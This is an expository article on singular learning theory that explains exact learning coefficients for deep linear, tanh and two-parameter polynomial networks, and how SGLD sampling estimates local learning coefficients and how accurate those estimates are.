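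O-minimality is a weaker notion of tameness that covers more networks but does not guarantee a volume exponent. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets in which every member that lies on the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard layers, including attention, pooling and normalization, belong to such structures, and that any fixed network built from them can learn from finitely many samples. But one of these structures contains the exponential function on the whole line, and therefore also exp(−1/w²), so the same guarantee can hold when the loss has no positive volume exponent.

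### Which theorems need new proofs

When the truth is realizable, the volume law gives an upper bound on the expected free energy even if K is not analytic.

The matching lower bound is harder because it has to control the random fluctuations. The analytic proof does this by factoring the log likelihood ratio and using the continuity of ξ_n. For a ReLU network with biases, a new proof would have to deal with kinks whose positions depend on the data. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy, his formula λ/n for the excess prediction error, and his justification for estimating λ from posterior samples all rely on controlling the fluctuations. These results may well hold for many ReLU networks, but showing that the volume exponent is rational is not enough to prove them.

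## For which networks are exact values known?

The largest networks with known exact learning coefficients are deep linear networks. One formula covers every depth and width, so computing the coefficient is hardly more difficult for a linear network with 100 million weights than for one with eight. For networks with nonlinear activation functions, exact values are known mainly for those with one hidden layer and one input, and for models with only two parameters.

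### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network with N layers multiplies its input x by N weight matrices in turn, so its output is W_N…W₁x. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d_N the number of outputs, and d₁ to d_{N−1} the widths of the hidden layers. The network can compute only linear functions, and Aoyagi assumes that the true function is one of them, given by a matrix of rank r.

Her formula, published in 2024, needs only the widths and r. First subtract r from every width and sort the results, so that M₀ ≤ M₁ ≤ … ≤ M_N. Then find the largest ℓ for which M₀ + … + M_ℓ is at least ℓM_ℓ. Let S be the sum of M₀ to M_ℓ, and Q the sum of their squares. The coefficient is

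λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 + (S² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

where a is S minus ℓ times the largest whole number below S/ℓ. The multiplicity m is a(ℓ − a) + 1.

One example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the true function is zero. The widths are 1, 1, 1 and r = 0, so ℓ = 2, S = 3, Q = 3 and a = 1. The formula gives λ = (9 + 1)/8 − 3/4 = 1/2 and m = 2. For this network K is proportional to w₁²w₂², and direct integration gave the same λ and m.

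With two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a true matrix of rank 0, S = 6, Q = 12 and a = 2, so λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2 and m = 1. The network has eight weights, so d/2 = 4. If the true matrix has rank 1 or 2, λ rises to 2, and the multiplicity m is 2 for rank 1 and 1 for rank 2.

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) shows that the λ given by the formula is half the codimension of W₀. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest part of W₀. In the network with widths 2, 2, 2 and a true function of zero, W₀ contains every pair of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0. Setting one matrix to zero fixes four weights, but pairs in which both matrices have rank 1 need to meet only three conditions: det W₁ = 0, det W₂ = 0, and W₂ sends the only direction that W₁ can output to zero. The codimension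 is therefore 3, and λ = 3/2.

The same idea works for any depth. Suppose that every layer has width h and the true function is zero. The matrices together must then lose a total rank of h. If the i-th matrix has rank h − e_i, the losses e_i add up to h, and the codimension is

(h² + e₁² + … + e_N²)/2.

The sum of squares is smallest when the loss is divided as equally as possible among the layers, and the term with a in Aoyagi's formula accounts for any remainder. Adding layers therefore lowers λ, but only up to a point, as the values for h = 100 show.

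| Layers | Weights | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 3,125 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,525 |

With 100 layers, each matrix loses a rank of 1, and further layers have nothing left to share.

When the true function is zero, the order of the widths does not affect λ either. Widths 2, 3, 2 and widths 2, 2, 3 both give λ = 2, although the first network has 12 weights and the second has 10. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who found this surprising, prove it with tools from topology. They expect that an elementary proof exists but do not have one. Once a layer is wide enough, widening it further does not change λ. With two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer, λ is 2 for every hidden width from 3 upwards.

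Aoyagi shows that adding biases to every layer raises λ by only half the number of outputs, because all the biases together just shift the output by one vector.

### Other minima of a linear network

Aoyagi's formula gives only the global λ, and many points of W₀ have a larger local coefficient. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) wanted exact values both where the local coefficient equals λ and where it is larger, so that they could benchmark sampling methods. For arbitrary minima, they relied on rank patterns, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use to classify the points of parameter space.

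A rank pattern lists the rank of every weight matrix and of every product of consecutive matrices. For a network with three matrices, these are the ranks of W₁, W₂, W₃, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and W₃W₂W₁. Two settings of the weights have the same pattern exactly when a change of basis in each layer turns one into the other. There are finitely many patterns, and all points of W₀ with the same pattern have the same local coefficient.

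In the network with widths 2, 2, 2 and a true function of zero, six combinations of ranks for W₁ and W₂ occur on W₀. If W₁ is invertible, W₂ must be zero, so K behaves like a sum of four squares and the local coefficient is 2. The local coefficient is also 2 if W₂ is invertible, since W₁ must then be zero. In the other four combinations, both matrices have rank at most 1 and the local coefficient is 3/2.

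In larger networks, W₀ consists of many sheets with different dimensions, and the coefficient at a point is half the smallest codimension of any sheet through that point. A network with widths 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 has only 163 weights, but when the true function is zero, its W₀ has five sheets of codimension 19 and many smaller ones. Each sheet corresponds to a maximal pattern, in which the ranks are as large as the rank of the whole product allows. Finding the sheets through a given point requires finding every maximal pattern whose ranks are all at least as large as those at the point. The ranks are whole numbers linked by inequalities, so the search becomes a sequence of constrained integer optimization problems.

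Hitchcock and Hoogland found these problems infeasible for large networks, so they used arbitrary minima only in networks with two to five layers and widths between 5 and 50 (up to about 10,000 weights). Aoyagi's formula applies without a search at the most degenerate minima, where every matrix and every partial product has the same rank r as the whole product. For these minima, the benchmark extends to about 100 million weights.

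The theory is also less settled for arbitrary minima. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi establish the half-codimension rule for the global coefficient and expect it to hold locally. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local rule as a theorem for networks whose layers all have the same width.

### What linear networks leave out

For other models, half the codimension of W₀ is only an upper bound on λ. Near a smooth point of W₀, K grows at most like the square of the distance from W₀, so all parameters within a distance of about √ε are within tolerance. If the codimension is c, the volume of this region shrinks like ε^(c/2), so λ is at most c/2. When K grows more slowly than the square of the distance, the volume within tolerance is larger and λ can be smaller.

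In deep linear networks, λ always equals the bound, but in nonlinear networks it can be far lower. For 100 tanh units with one input and a true function of zero, W₀ has codimension 100, so the bound is 50, but the exact value of λ is 5. It is lower because parameters with small input weights can fit almost perfectly even when they are much further than √ε from W₀.

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that linear networks therefore do not show the full range of possible degeneracy, and that this limits what their benchmark implies for other models. A sampler could do well on all of their test networks and still fail when λ is a tenth of the half-codimension.

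### Any polynomial in two parameters

The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues restricts the number of parameters instead of the kind of model. It is the first to compute the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables, and it builds on a method that Alexander Varchenko introduced in 1976.

Varchenko's method uses the Newton polygon. For a polynomial in x and y, each term x^α y^β gives a point (α, β), and the polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of them. Its boundary crosses the diagonal at a point (δ, δ), and 1/δ is a candidate for λ. For x² + y², the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so δ = 1 and the candidate is 1, which is correct.

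For K = (y − x²)² the candidate is wrong. Multiplying out gives

y² − 2x²y + x⁴,

whose three points (0, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0) lie on one line. The line crosses the diagonal at δ = 4/3, which suggests λ = 3/4. But K ≤ ε means that y is within √ε of the parabola y = x². These points form a strip whose area shrinks like √ε, so λ = 1/2. The polygon depends on which terms occur and not on their coefficients, and here the coefficients make K a perfect square. With y′ = y − x² as a new coordinate, K is simply y′². The boundary of the new polygon crosses the diagonal at δ = 2, which gives the correct value.

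The algorithm detects such cases from the edges of the polygon. Setting x = 1 in the terms on the edge gives y² − 2y + 1 = (y − 1)², which has a double root at 1. The polygon is misleading if a root's multiplicity is greater than δ, as it is here, since 2 is greater than 4/3. The algorithm then substitutes y + x² for y, draws the new polygon and checks again. Such a substitution has Jacobian 1, so it preserves area.

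Varchenko's original procedure may never stop. For K = (y − x − xy)², the zero set is the curve

y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + …,

and each substitution removes only one term of the series. The successive candidates are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach the true value 1/2 but never reach it.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that the algorithm can stop after fewer than (d_y + 1/2)d_x substitutions, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in x and y. If the polygon is still misleading at that point, λ is 1 divided by the multiplicity of the offending root. In this example the limit is 5 and the root is double, so the algorithm returns 1/2. The number of arithmetic operations grows like d_x²d_y⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

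They tried the algorithm on networks with a polynomial activation function, which raises its input to the power r. To keep the number of parameters at two, all L layers share one 2 × 2 weight matrix with rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²). The true function is zero. As in the tanh example, a sum of squares can replace K. Here it is the sum of the squared coefficients of the output polynomial. The table gives the local coefficient at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.

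| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| r = 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | over an hour |
| r = 4 | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | over an hour | over an hour |

All twelve values fit the formula

λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)).

A volume estimate shows that λ is at most the formula's value for every r and L. For small η, let θ₁ have size up to η and θ₁ + θ₂ size up to η². This region has area of order η³, and in it all the entries of the weight matrix are at most of order η². The matrix enters the output D = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1) times, counting repetitions, so K is at most of order η^(4D). The area is therefore of order ε^(3/(4D)), and since D = (r^L − 1)/(r − 1), this is the exponent in the formula. In the twelve cases that finished, the exact results show that λ equals the formula's value.

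Running times rose steeply with depth. A single layer took about 0.05 seconds, and five layers with r = 2 took 220 seconds. Four layers with r = 3 took almost 20 minutes, nearly three quarters of it spent multiplying out the polynomial before the algorithm could start. That polynomial has degree 160. The smallest polynomial for which the computation did not finish within an hour, at r = 4 and L = 4, has degree 340. Sampling took seven to ten minutes per model on other hardware, and its estimates were 10% to 75% too low.

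Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues write that Varchenko's algorithm does not readily extend to models with more than two parameters. In two dimensions, some analytic change of variable always makes the Newton polygon give the right answer, and it only has to straighten one curve, given by a power series in a single variable. The two-unit tanh network illustrates the difficulty in higher dimensions. The substitution a′ = a₂ + a₁t relied on the ratio t = b₁/b₂, which is not a power series in the original weights and became a coordinate only after a blow-up.

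The algorithm can still be applied to slices of a large network in which all but two weights are frozen. It gives the exact coefficient for a slice if K is equivalent to a polynomial in the two free weights. These exact values could be used to check sampled estimates for parts of a network. However, the coefficient of such a slice is never more than 1, and it does not determine the coefficient of the whole network.

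### Upper bounds for one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer and several inputs, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* extends the shopping rule from the tanh example. Suppose the network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and the true function is zero. The customer has a budget of NH and wants at most MH items. The prices are the exponents in the power series of the activation function. At price p, the shop stocks M items for each monomial of degree p in the N inputs. The number of items bought is an upper bound on 2λ.

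For a network with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the upper bound on λ is half the largest number of monomials in the inputs, up to ten, whose degrees sum to at most 20. Each monomial can be used once, and fractions are allowed. For tanh, there are two monomials of degree 1, four of degree 3 and six of degree 5. The first six have a total degree of 14, and the remaining 6 allows 1.2 monomials of degree 5, which gives 7.2 monomials and λ ≤ 3.6. For GELU, the available degrees are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which allows eight monomials, so λ ≤ 4. For comparison, the network has 30 weights, so d/2 is 15.

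With one input, the rule gives the exact value for tanh and other activation functions with evenly spaced exponents. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, have unevenly spaced exponents, so the rule in general gives only a bound for them, even with one input.

With several inputs, the bound can be too high, as it was for the linear network with widths 2, 2, 2. For widths h, h, h with h even and a true function of zero, the bound is h²/2 and the exact value is 3h²/8. When h = 2, the proof follows only directions in which the matrix of input weights is invertible, where all four output weights must be zero, giving four conditions. The bound is too high because the proof leaves out the directions containing the larger sheet, on which both matrices have rank 1.

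### Other solved models

Mathematicians have also worked out coefficients for several statistical models that are not neural networks in the usual sense. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list mixture models, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and restricted Boltzmann machines, which connect a layer of visible random units to a layer of hidden ones. Aoyagi also mentions tree-shaped models with hidden variables. Each family of models has a separate proof designed for its algebra, and some results are bounds instead of exact values. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) covers models of how people answer test questions.

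Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, solve a class defined by the form of K itself. They derive formulas for functions that are products of linear factors, such as

w₁²w₂²(w₁ − w₂)²,

and provide a program that evaluates them for any number of parameters. Each set on which some of the factors vanish together contributes a ratio, namely its codimension divided by the total power of those factors. In the example, each of the three lines has the ratio 1/2. All three factors vanish at the origin, which has codimension 2, and their powers add up to 6. The ratio there is 1/3, so λ = 1/3.

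Few neural networks fit this form. The zero set of a product of linear factors always has codimension 1, but even the two-unit tanh network has a zero set of codimension 2 when the true function is zero.

The table compares the main solved cases. Each requires knowing the true function or distribution, or at least the structural facts about it that determine W₀.

| Model | Size | Simplifying assumption |
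|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network, most degenerate minima | any depth and width | no activation function; the truth is linear |
| Deep linear network, arbitrary minima | about 10,000 weights in practice | as above, with equal widths |
| Tanh network, one hidden layer | any number of hidden units | one input |
| Tanh network, one hidden layer, several inputs | up to four hidden units; bounds for larger networks | the truth is a smaller network of the same kind |
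| GELU or SiLU network, one hidden layer | any size, but in general only upper bounds | the truth is a smaller network of the same kind |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | any size, with exceptions | moving kinks add no terms of their own |
| Any model with a polynomial K | two parameters | an explicit polynomial equivalent to K |
| Any model whose K is a product of linear factors | any number of parameters | W₀ has codimension 1 |
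| Boltzmann machines, mixtures, factor analysis | varies by model | the model contains the true distribution |

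## How does sampling estimate the coefficient without resolving singularities?

Sampling methods draw parameters at random, favouring those with low loss, and measure how far their loss lies above the minimum on average. The volume law determines this average for any given λ, so the methods can estimate λ from it without a change of coordinates.

### From volumes to an average

Suppose for now that we can evaluate K(w) at any w, and that m = 1. The volume of parameters with K(w) ≤ t is then about c t^λ. Differentiating this shows that the volume with K between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt.

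Now draw parameters with probability proportional to exp(−nβK(w)), where n is the number of data points and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. The excess loss t of a random draw has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), and its average is

∫ t^λ exp(−nβt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt) dt.

The integral in the numerator equals Γ(λ+1)/(nβ)^(λ+1), and the one in the denominator equals Γ(λ)/(nβ)^λ, where Γ is the gamma function. Since Γ(λ+1) = λΓ(λ), the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the measured average by nβ therefore gives λ.

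A quadratic loss confirms this. If K = w₁² + … + w_d², the weight exp(−nβK) makes the d parameters independent Gaussians, each with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of K is then d/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives d/2, the value for a regular model. For K = w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives the correct λ = 1/4. Physicists know the quadratic case as the equipartition theorem. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes λ as the specific heat of a low-temperature system whose energy is the loss.

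### Replacing K with the training loss

Nobody can evaluate K for a real network. Watanabe proved that the training loss L_n, which can be computed from the data, can replace K if β is small enough. His paper, posted in 2012 and published in 2013, introduced the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

Random variation in the data makes the coefficient harder to estimate because it adds a fluctuation of order √(nK(w)) to nL_n(w). At β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, this fluctuation is typically as large as nK itself. A smaller β spreads the draws over parameters with higher loss, where nK is of order 1/β while the fluctuation grows only to order 1/√β. Watanabe sets β = 1/log n. For a million data points, β is about 0.07, so nK is of order 14 and the fluctuation is of order 4.

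Watanabe chose this value to estimate the free energy F_n. Let A(β) be the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−nβL_n(w)). F_n is the area under A(β) between β = 0 and β = 1. A(β) decreases as β increases, so it equals F_n at exactly one β. Since A(β) is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, and F_n is about nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, the two agree when β is close to 1/log n. WBIC is A(1/log n). One run of a sampler can estimate it, while the older method samples at many temperatures and adds up the results, which Watanabe describes as requiring a huge amount of computation.

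His main theorem states that

WBIC = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + O_p(1),

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and dividing by log n leaves λ with an error of order 1/√(log n). That error shrinks very slowly, because √(log n) is 2.6 for a thousand data points and only 3.7 for a million. In some models, including all regular ones, U_n is zero and the error is smaller.

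The formula still contains L_n(w₀), and w₀ is unknown because it minimizes L instead of L_n. Watanabe avoids it by using two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, both proportional to 1/log n:

λ ≈ [A(β₁) − A(β₂)] / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

He did not even need a second run, since reweighting the draws from the first gives A(β₂).

Watanabe drew his samples with the Metropolis method, which proposes a random step and accepts or rejects it according to the likelihood of the whole dataset. His networks had at most 72 weights and 500 data points, and each run took 250,000 steps. This method would be far too slow for a large network, and the sampler would also have to find every important minimum.

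### The local estimator

Lau and colleagues changed both parts of the method in a paper first posted in 2023 and published in 2025. They sample only around one trained parameter w*, and they use minibatches, small random subsets of the data. Their distribution is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where the second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*. The estimate of the local learning coefficient is

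λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

To draw from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each step replaces w with

w − (η/2) [nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + N(0, η).

Here η is the step size, L_B is the average loss on a minibatch B, and N(0, η) is fresh Gaussian noise with variance η in every coordinate. The first term in the bracket moves w towards lower loss, and the second pulls it back towards w*. The noise keeps w from settling at a single point. With full-data gradients, very small steps and mild conditions, w in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability under the target distribution.

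A minibatch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. The update multiplies this noise by η, so its variance is proportional to η², whereas the noise added deliberately has variance η. Minibatch noise therefore matters less as the step size η shrinks, but some remains at any fixed step size. Furman and Lau point out that using minibatches gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

The whole procedure takes five steps:

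1. Start at the trained parameter w*.
2. Apply the update thousands of times, recording the minibatch loss at each step.
3. Discard the early steps, known as the burn-in, during which the loss is still rising from its value at w*.
4. Average the remaining losses.
5. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The recorded losses require no extra computation, because computing the gradient already requires them. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The open-source package DevInterp runs the procedure with a single function call, and its manual, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, includes an example for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The package can also restrict the sampling to part of a network, such as one attention head, while the other weights stay fixed.

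### What each setting trades off

A single direction shows how the settings affect the result. Suppose that the loss rises like κu²/2 at distance u from w*, where κ is the curvature, and ignore minibatch noise. This direction should contribute 1/2 to the estimate. After many SGLD steps, it actually contributes

½ × nβκ/(nβκ + γ) × 1/(1 − η(nβκ + γ)/4).

The second factor is below 1, so the pull lowers the estimate. The third is above 1, so the finite step size raises it. If η(nβκ + γ) reaches 4, the steps overshoot by more each time and the chain diverges. The chain needs on the order of 1/(η(nβκ + γ)) steps to settle, so gently curved directions take the longest.

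The most sharply curved direction limits the step size η, while the flattest determines how many steps the chain needs. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. In their experience, steps that are too small lead to underestimates because the chain doesn't settle in time, and steps that are too large lead to overestimates or numerical overflow. They suggest monitoring the acceptance probability, the chance that an exact version of the sampler would accept each step, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average is a sign of numerical error and means the steps should be smaller, although they write the opposite in their guide, apparently by mistake.

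Many researchers now use preconditioned SGLD, which scales the step in each coordinate according to the size of recent gradients. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses it for transformer language models, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses it for agents trained by trial and error, with regret in place of the usual loss. Preconditioned SGLD was also the most effective of the five samplers Hitchcock and Hoogland tested.

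If γ, the strength of the pull toward w*, is too large, the pull hides the shape of the loss in gently curved directions. If it is too small, the chain can drift to a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate can become negative. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10.

Even with this pull, the sampler can move far from the chosen point. For example, the squaring network has loss K = b²a⁴, and its local coefficient at b = 0, a = 1 is 1/2. With γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000 (the value of n/log n for a million data points), more than 90% of the target distribution lies where |a| < 1/2. A perfect sampler would therefore return about 1/4, the coefficient at a = 0, rather than 1/2.

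In practice, a chain stays near w* partly because it is short. Lau and colleagues sampled their largest linear networks, with about 100 million weights, for 50,000 steps at η = 2 × 10⁻⁸. In a direction where the loss is flat, the noise then moves each weight by only about √(50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03, whereas the Gaussian pull with γ = 1 would allow a distance of about 1. Longer chains settle better but can also wander further. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it central to explaining why the method works to understand which region such chains effectively explore.

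Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and in their main experiments they discarded the first 90% as burn-in. In a sweep on bracket sequences, however, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) averages over all 210 updates for the full model, including a nominal burn-in of 150. If the loss is still rising during those 150 updates, including them lowers the estimate.

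The inverse temperature β, through the product nβ, determines how far up the loss surface the sampler reaches. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but also noisier because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler can cross into other basins.

Watanabe's formula gives nβ = n/log n, but researchers now often use much smaller values. In the DevInterp example nβ is 30, and in the sweep on bracket sequences it is 1.77. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 60 means the average loss was 2 above its value at w*. For a language model, whose loss is measured in natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct next word was about a seventh of what it was at w*.

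No single combination of sampler settings suits every network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ across five experiments, tuned for numerical stability. Timaeus' *devinterp* package documents a tool that by default tries eight step sizes with eight inverse temperatures and plots the estimates, so that a user can look for a region where they agree. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that such calibration can be demanding when no exact value is available for comparison.

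### How sampling avoids the obstacles

The sampler needs no charts because it draws more often from regions with more low-loss volume. For the two-unit tanh network with a true function of zero, an ideal sampler's estimate would approach 2/3 without any blow-ups or the substitution a′ = a₂ + a₁t. Each update needs one gradient, and the compute for that gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Larger networks can also need more steps, but Lau and colleagues needed only five times as many for 100 million weights as for a thousand.

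The true function and the input distribution affect the estimate only through the data, so sampling doesn't require a formula for K or the equations of W₀. L and K differ by an unknown constant, which cancels when L_n(w*) is subtracted from the average loss over the samples.

The procedure also runs on non-analytic networks. Furman and Lau applied it to ReLU networks with two hidden layers, where software can compute a gradient everywhere except at the kinks. The gamma function calculation needs only the volume law, which holds for many piecewise analytic losses. However, Watanabe's theorem about replacing K with L_n assumes analyticity, so it does not cover these networks. Top-k expert routing can make the loss jump. The gradient on either side of a jump contains no information about it, so SGLD does not sample the intended distribution there, even with tiny steps.

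### What the estimate gives up

Sampling gives a decimal estimate with random error, and the estimate need not be rational. An estimate of 0.65 for the two-unit network is not enough to show that λ is the sum of 1/2 and 1/6, or to rule out nearby fractions such as 5/8.

The estimate also does not separate λ from the multiplicity m. If m is greater than 1, nβ times the average excess loss is approximately

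λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

For K = w₁²w₂² with both parameters between −1 and 1, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 and its multiplicity m is 2. Even with perfect sampling, the estimate of λ is 0.41 at nβ = 10,000 and only 0.45 at nβ = 100 million.

w* may not be a minimum of the population loss L, and the estimator measures the loss around w* on the same data used to find it. Watanabe warns against replacing L_n(w₀) with the smallest training loss in singular models, because fitting the noise can lower the total training loss by much more than the d/2 expected in a regular model. Using the lower baseline raises the estimate by the difference in total training loss divided by log n.

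Stopping before a minimum has the opposite effect. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case in which the loss near w* is a plain slope with gradient g. The chain slides downhill until the pull stops it, and the estimate becomes

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, this is −9, although the loss has no curvature at all.

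Cai therefore uses the variance of the loss instead of its average. In the gamma calculation the variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ, without the baseline L_n(w*). Cai takes this approach from Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) and adds a correction for minibatch noise, which inflates the variance. Cai measures the noise by evaluating the loss on several minibatches at the same parameter. In a small image classifier partway through training, the correction removed 77.5% of the raw variance. On the plain slope, however, the variance method returns +9 instead of −9, so the result looks like a genuine coefficient.

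## How accurate are the sampled estimates?

Sampled estimates come close to the exact learning coefficient in deep linear networks if researchers tune the sampler to the size of the network. A harder test used networks with polynomial activation functions and kept the same sampler setting throughout. Every estimate in that test was too low, the worst by 75%. No theorem predicts which of these results a new network will resemble, and most trained networks have no known exact value for comparison.

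### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues built random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and then, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random lower rank. Each network generated its own data, without noise, from inputs between −10 and 10, so its weights were an exact minimum of the loss. They started the sampler at those weights and compared its estimate with the value from Aoyagi's formula.

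The estimates followed the formula closely across the whole range of sizes, and did so again when the sampler started from weights found by ordinary training. Furman and Lau first reported the agreement at 100 million weights in 2024.

The test is less strict than it looks, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient on W₀, while the sampler explores the loss around one particular point, where the true value can be higher. For example, if a network consists of an invertible 100 × 100 matrix followed by a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 50, the local coefficient is 5,000 but the formula gives 4,687.5. An estimate that matched the formula would be about 6% too low. With lower ranks and more layers, the local coefficient can approach twice the formula's value.

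Lau and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each size class. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, because larger networks tend to need smaller steps to stay stable. They report results for 99 or 100 networks in each of the four smaller classes, 93 networks with about ten million weights, and 54 with about 100 million. Computing resources limited the number of runs, and some chains diverged.

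### Five samplers at points with known coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the doubt about the reference value by sampling only at points where the local coefficient is known. In their four classes of large networks, these points were always the most degenerate minima. They tested 100 networks in each class, each with a million data points. They ran every chain for 50,000 steps and used only the last 5,000 for the estimate.

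They compared plain SGLD with four related samplers. Two use preconditioning like that of the standard optimizers RMSProp and Adam. The other two, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) and a stochastic gradient thermostat (SGNHT), give the parameters momentum.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. The RMSProp and Adam versions worked over a wide range of step sizes. For plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Those averages include only the runs that didn't diverge, which may not be typical.

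The samplers also differ in how easy it is to tell when they fail. Once the step size is too large, the RMSProp version returns estimates far above d/2, which no learning coefficient can exceed here, and its loss record shows large spikes. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no clear sign that it is failing. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore consider the RMSProp version's abrupt failure an advantage.

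Many applications need only the order of the coefficients, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the network with the larger coefficient received the larger estimate. In the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some step sizes too small to give accurate estimates. But this ranking task was fairly easy. In the class with ten million weights, the layer widths varied between 500 and 2,000, so many pairs of coefficients differed severalfold. The coefficients at two stages in the training of a single network can be much closer.

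A separate experiment compared the most degenerate minima with arbitrary ones, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at the arbitrary minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps helped little and caused more runs to fail. The multiplicity m explains little of this underestimate. In these networks m is at most 7, so the correction (m − 1)/log(nβ) is at most about 0.5, while the coefficients range from 7.5 to more than a thousand.

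The RMSProp and Adam versions had the opposite problem. They overestimated the coefficient at arbitrary minima, but only slightly or not at all at the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks but fell behind in the larger ones. No test covers arbitrary minima in large networks.

These differences matter when researchers follow a network through training, because training that changes how degenerate the weights are can also change the sampler's error.

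### Polynomial networks with two parameters

In the polynomial networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, λ can be far below half the codimension of W₀, unlike in deep linear networks. With five layers and squaring activations, λ is 3/124, while half the codimension is 1.

The estimates for every network come from SGLD with step size η = 10⁻⁵, pull strength γ = 1 and five chains of 10,000 steps. The table lists each estimate by number of layers L and activation degree r, with its shortfall from the exact value in brackets.

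| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.154 (38.4%) | 0.038 (64.5%) | 0.014 (72.0%) | 0.006 (75.2%) |
| r = 3 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.081 (56.8%) | 0.025 (56.7%) | 0.007 (62.7%) | failed |
| r = 4 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.093 (38.0%) | 0.019 (46.8%) | failed | failed |

The entries for L = 1 are identical because the activation function acts only between layers. In the three failed cases, the sampler ran into numerical overflow or a similar error.

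Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that SGLD is sensitive to its settings and that they used only one. A loss with one parameter shows how much this could matter. If K = w⁴⁰, so that λ = 1/40, and nβ = 1,000, the loss has almost no effect until |w| reaches about 0.84, and then it rises steeply. A chain that starts at zero moves only by random noise until it gets there. With η = 10⁻⁵, the noise carries it about 0.3 in 10,000 steps, and reaching 0.84 takes roughly 70,000. For K = w⁴, the chain has to travel only about 0.18, which takes about 3,000 steps. A chain long enough for a shallow network can therefore be much too short for a deep one.

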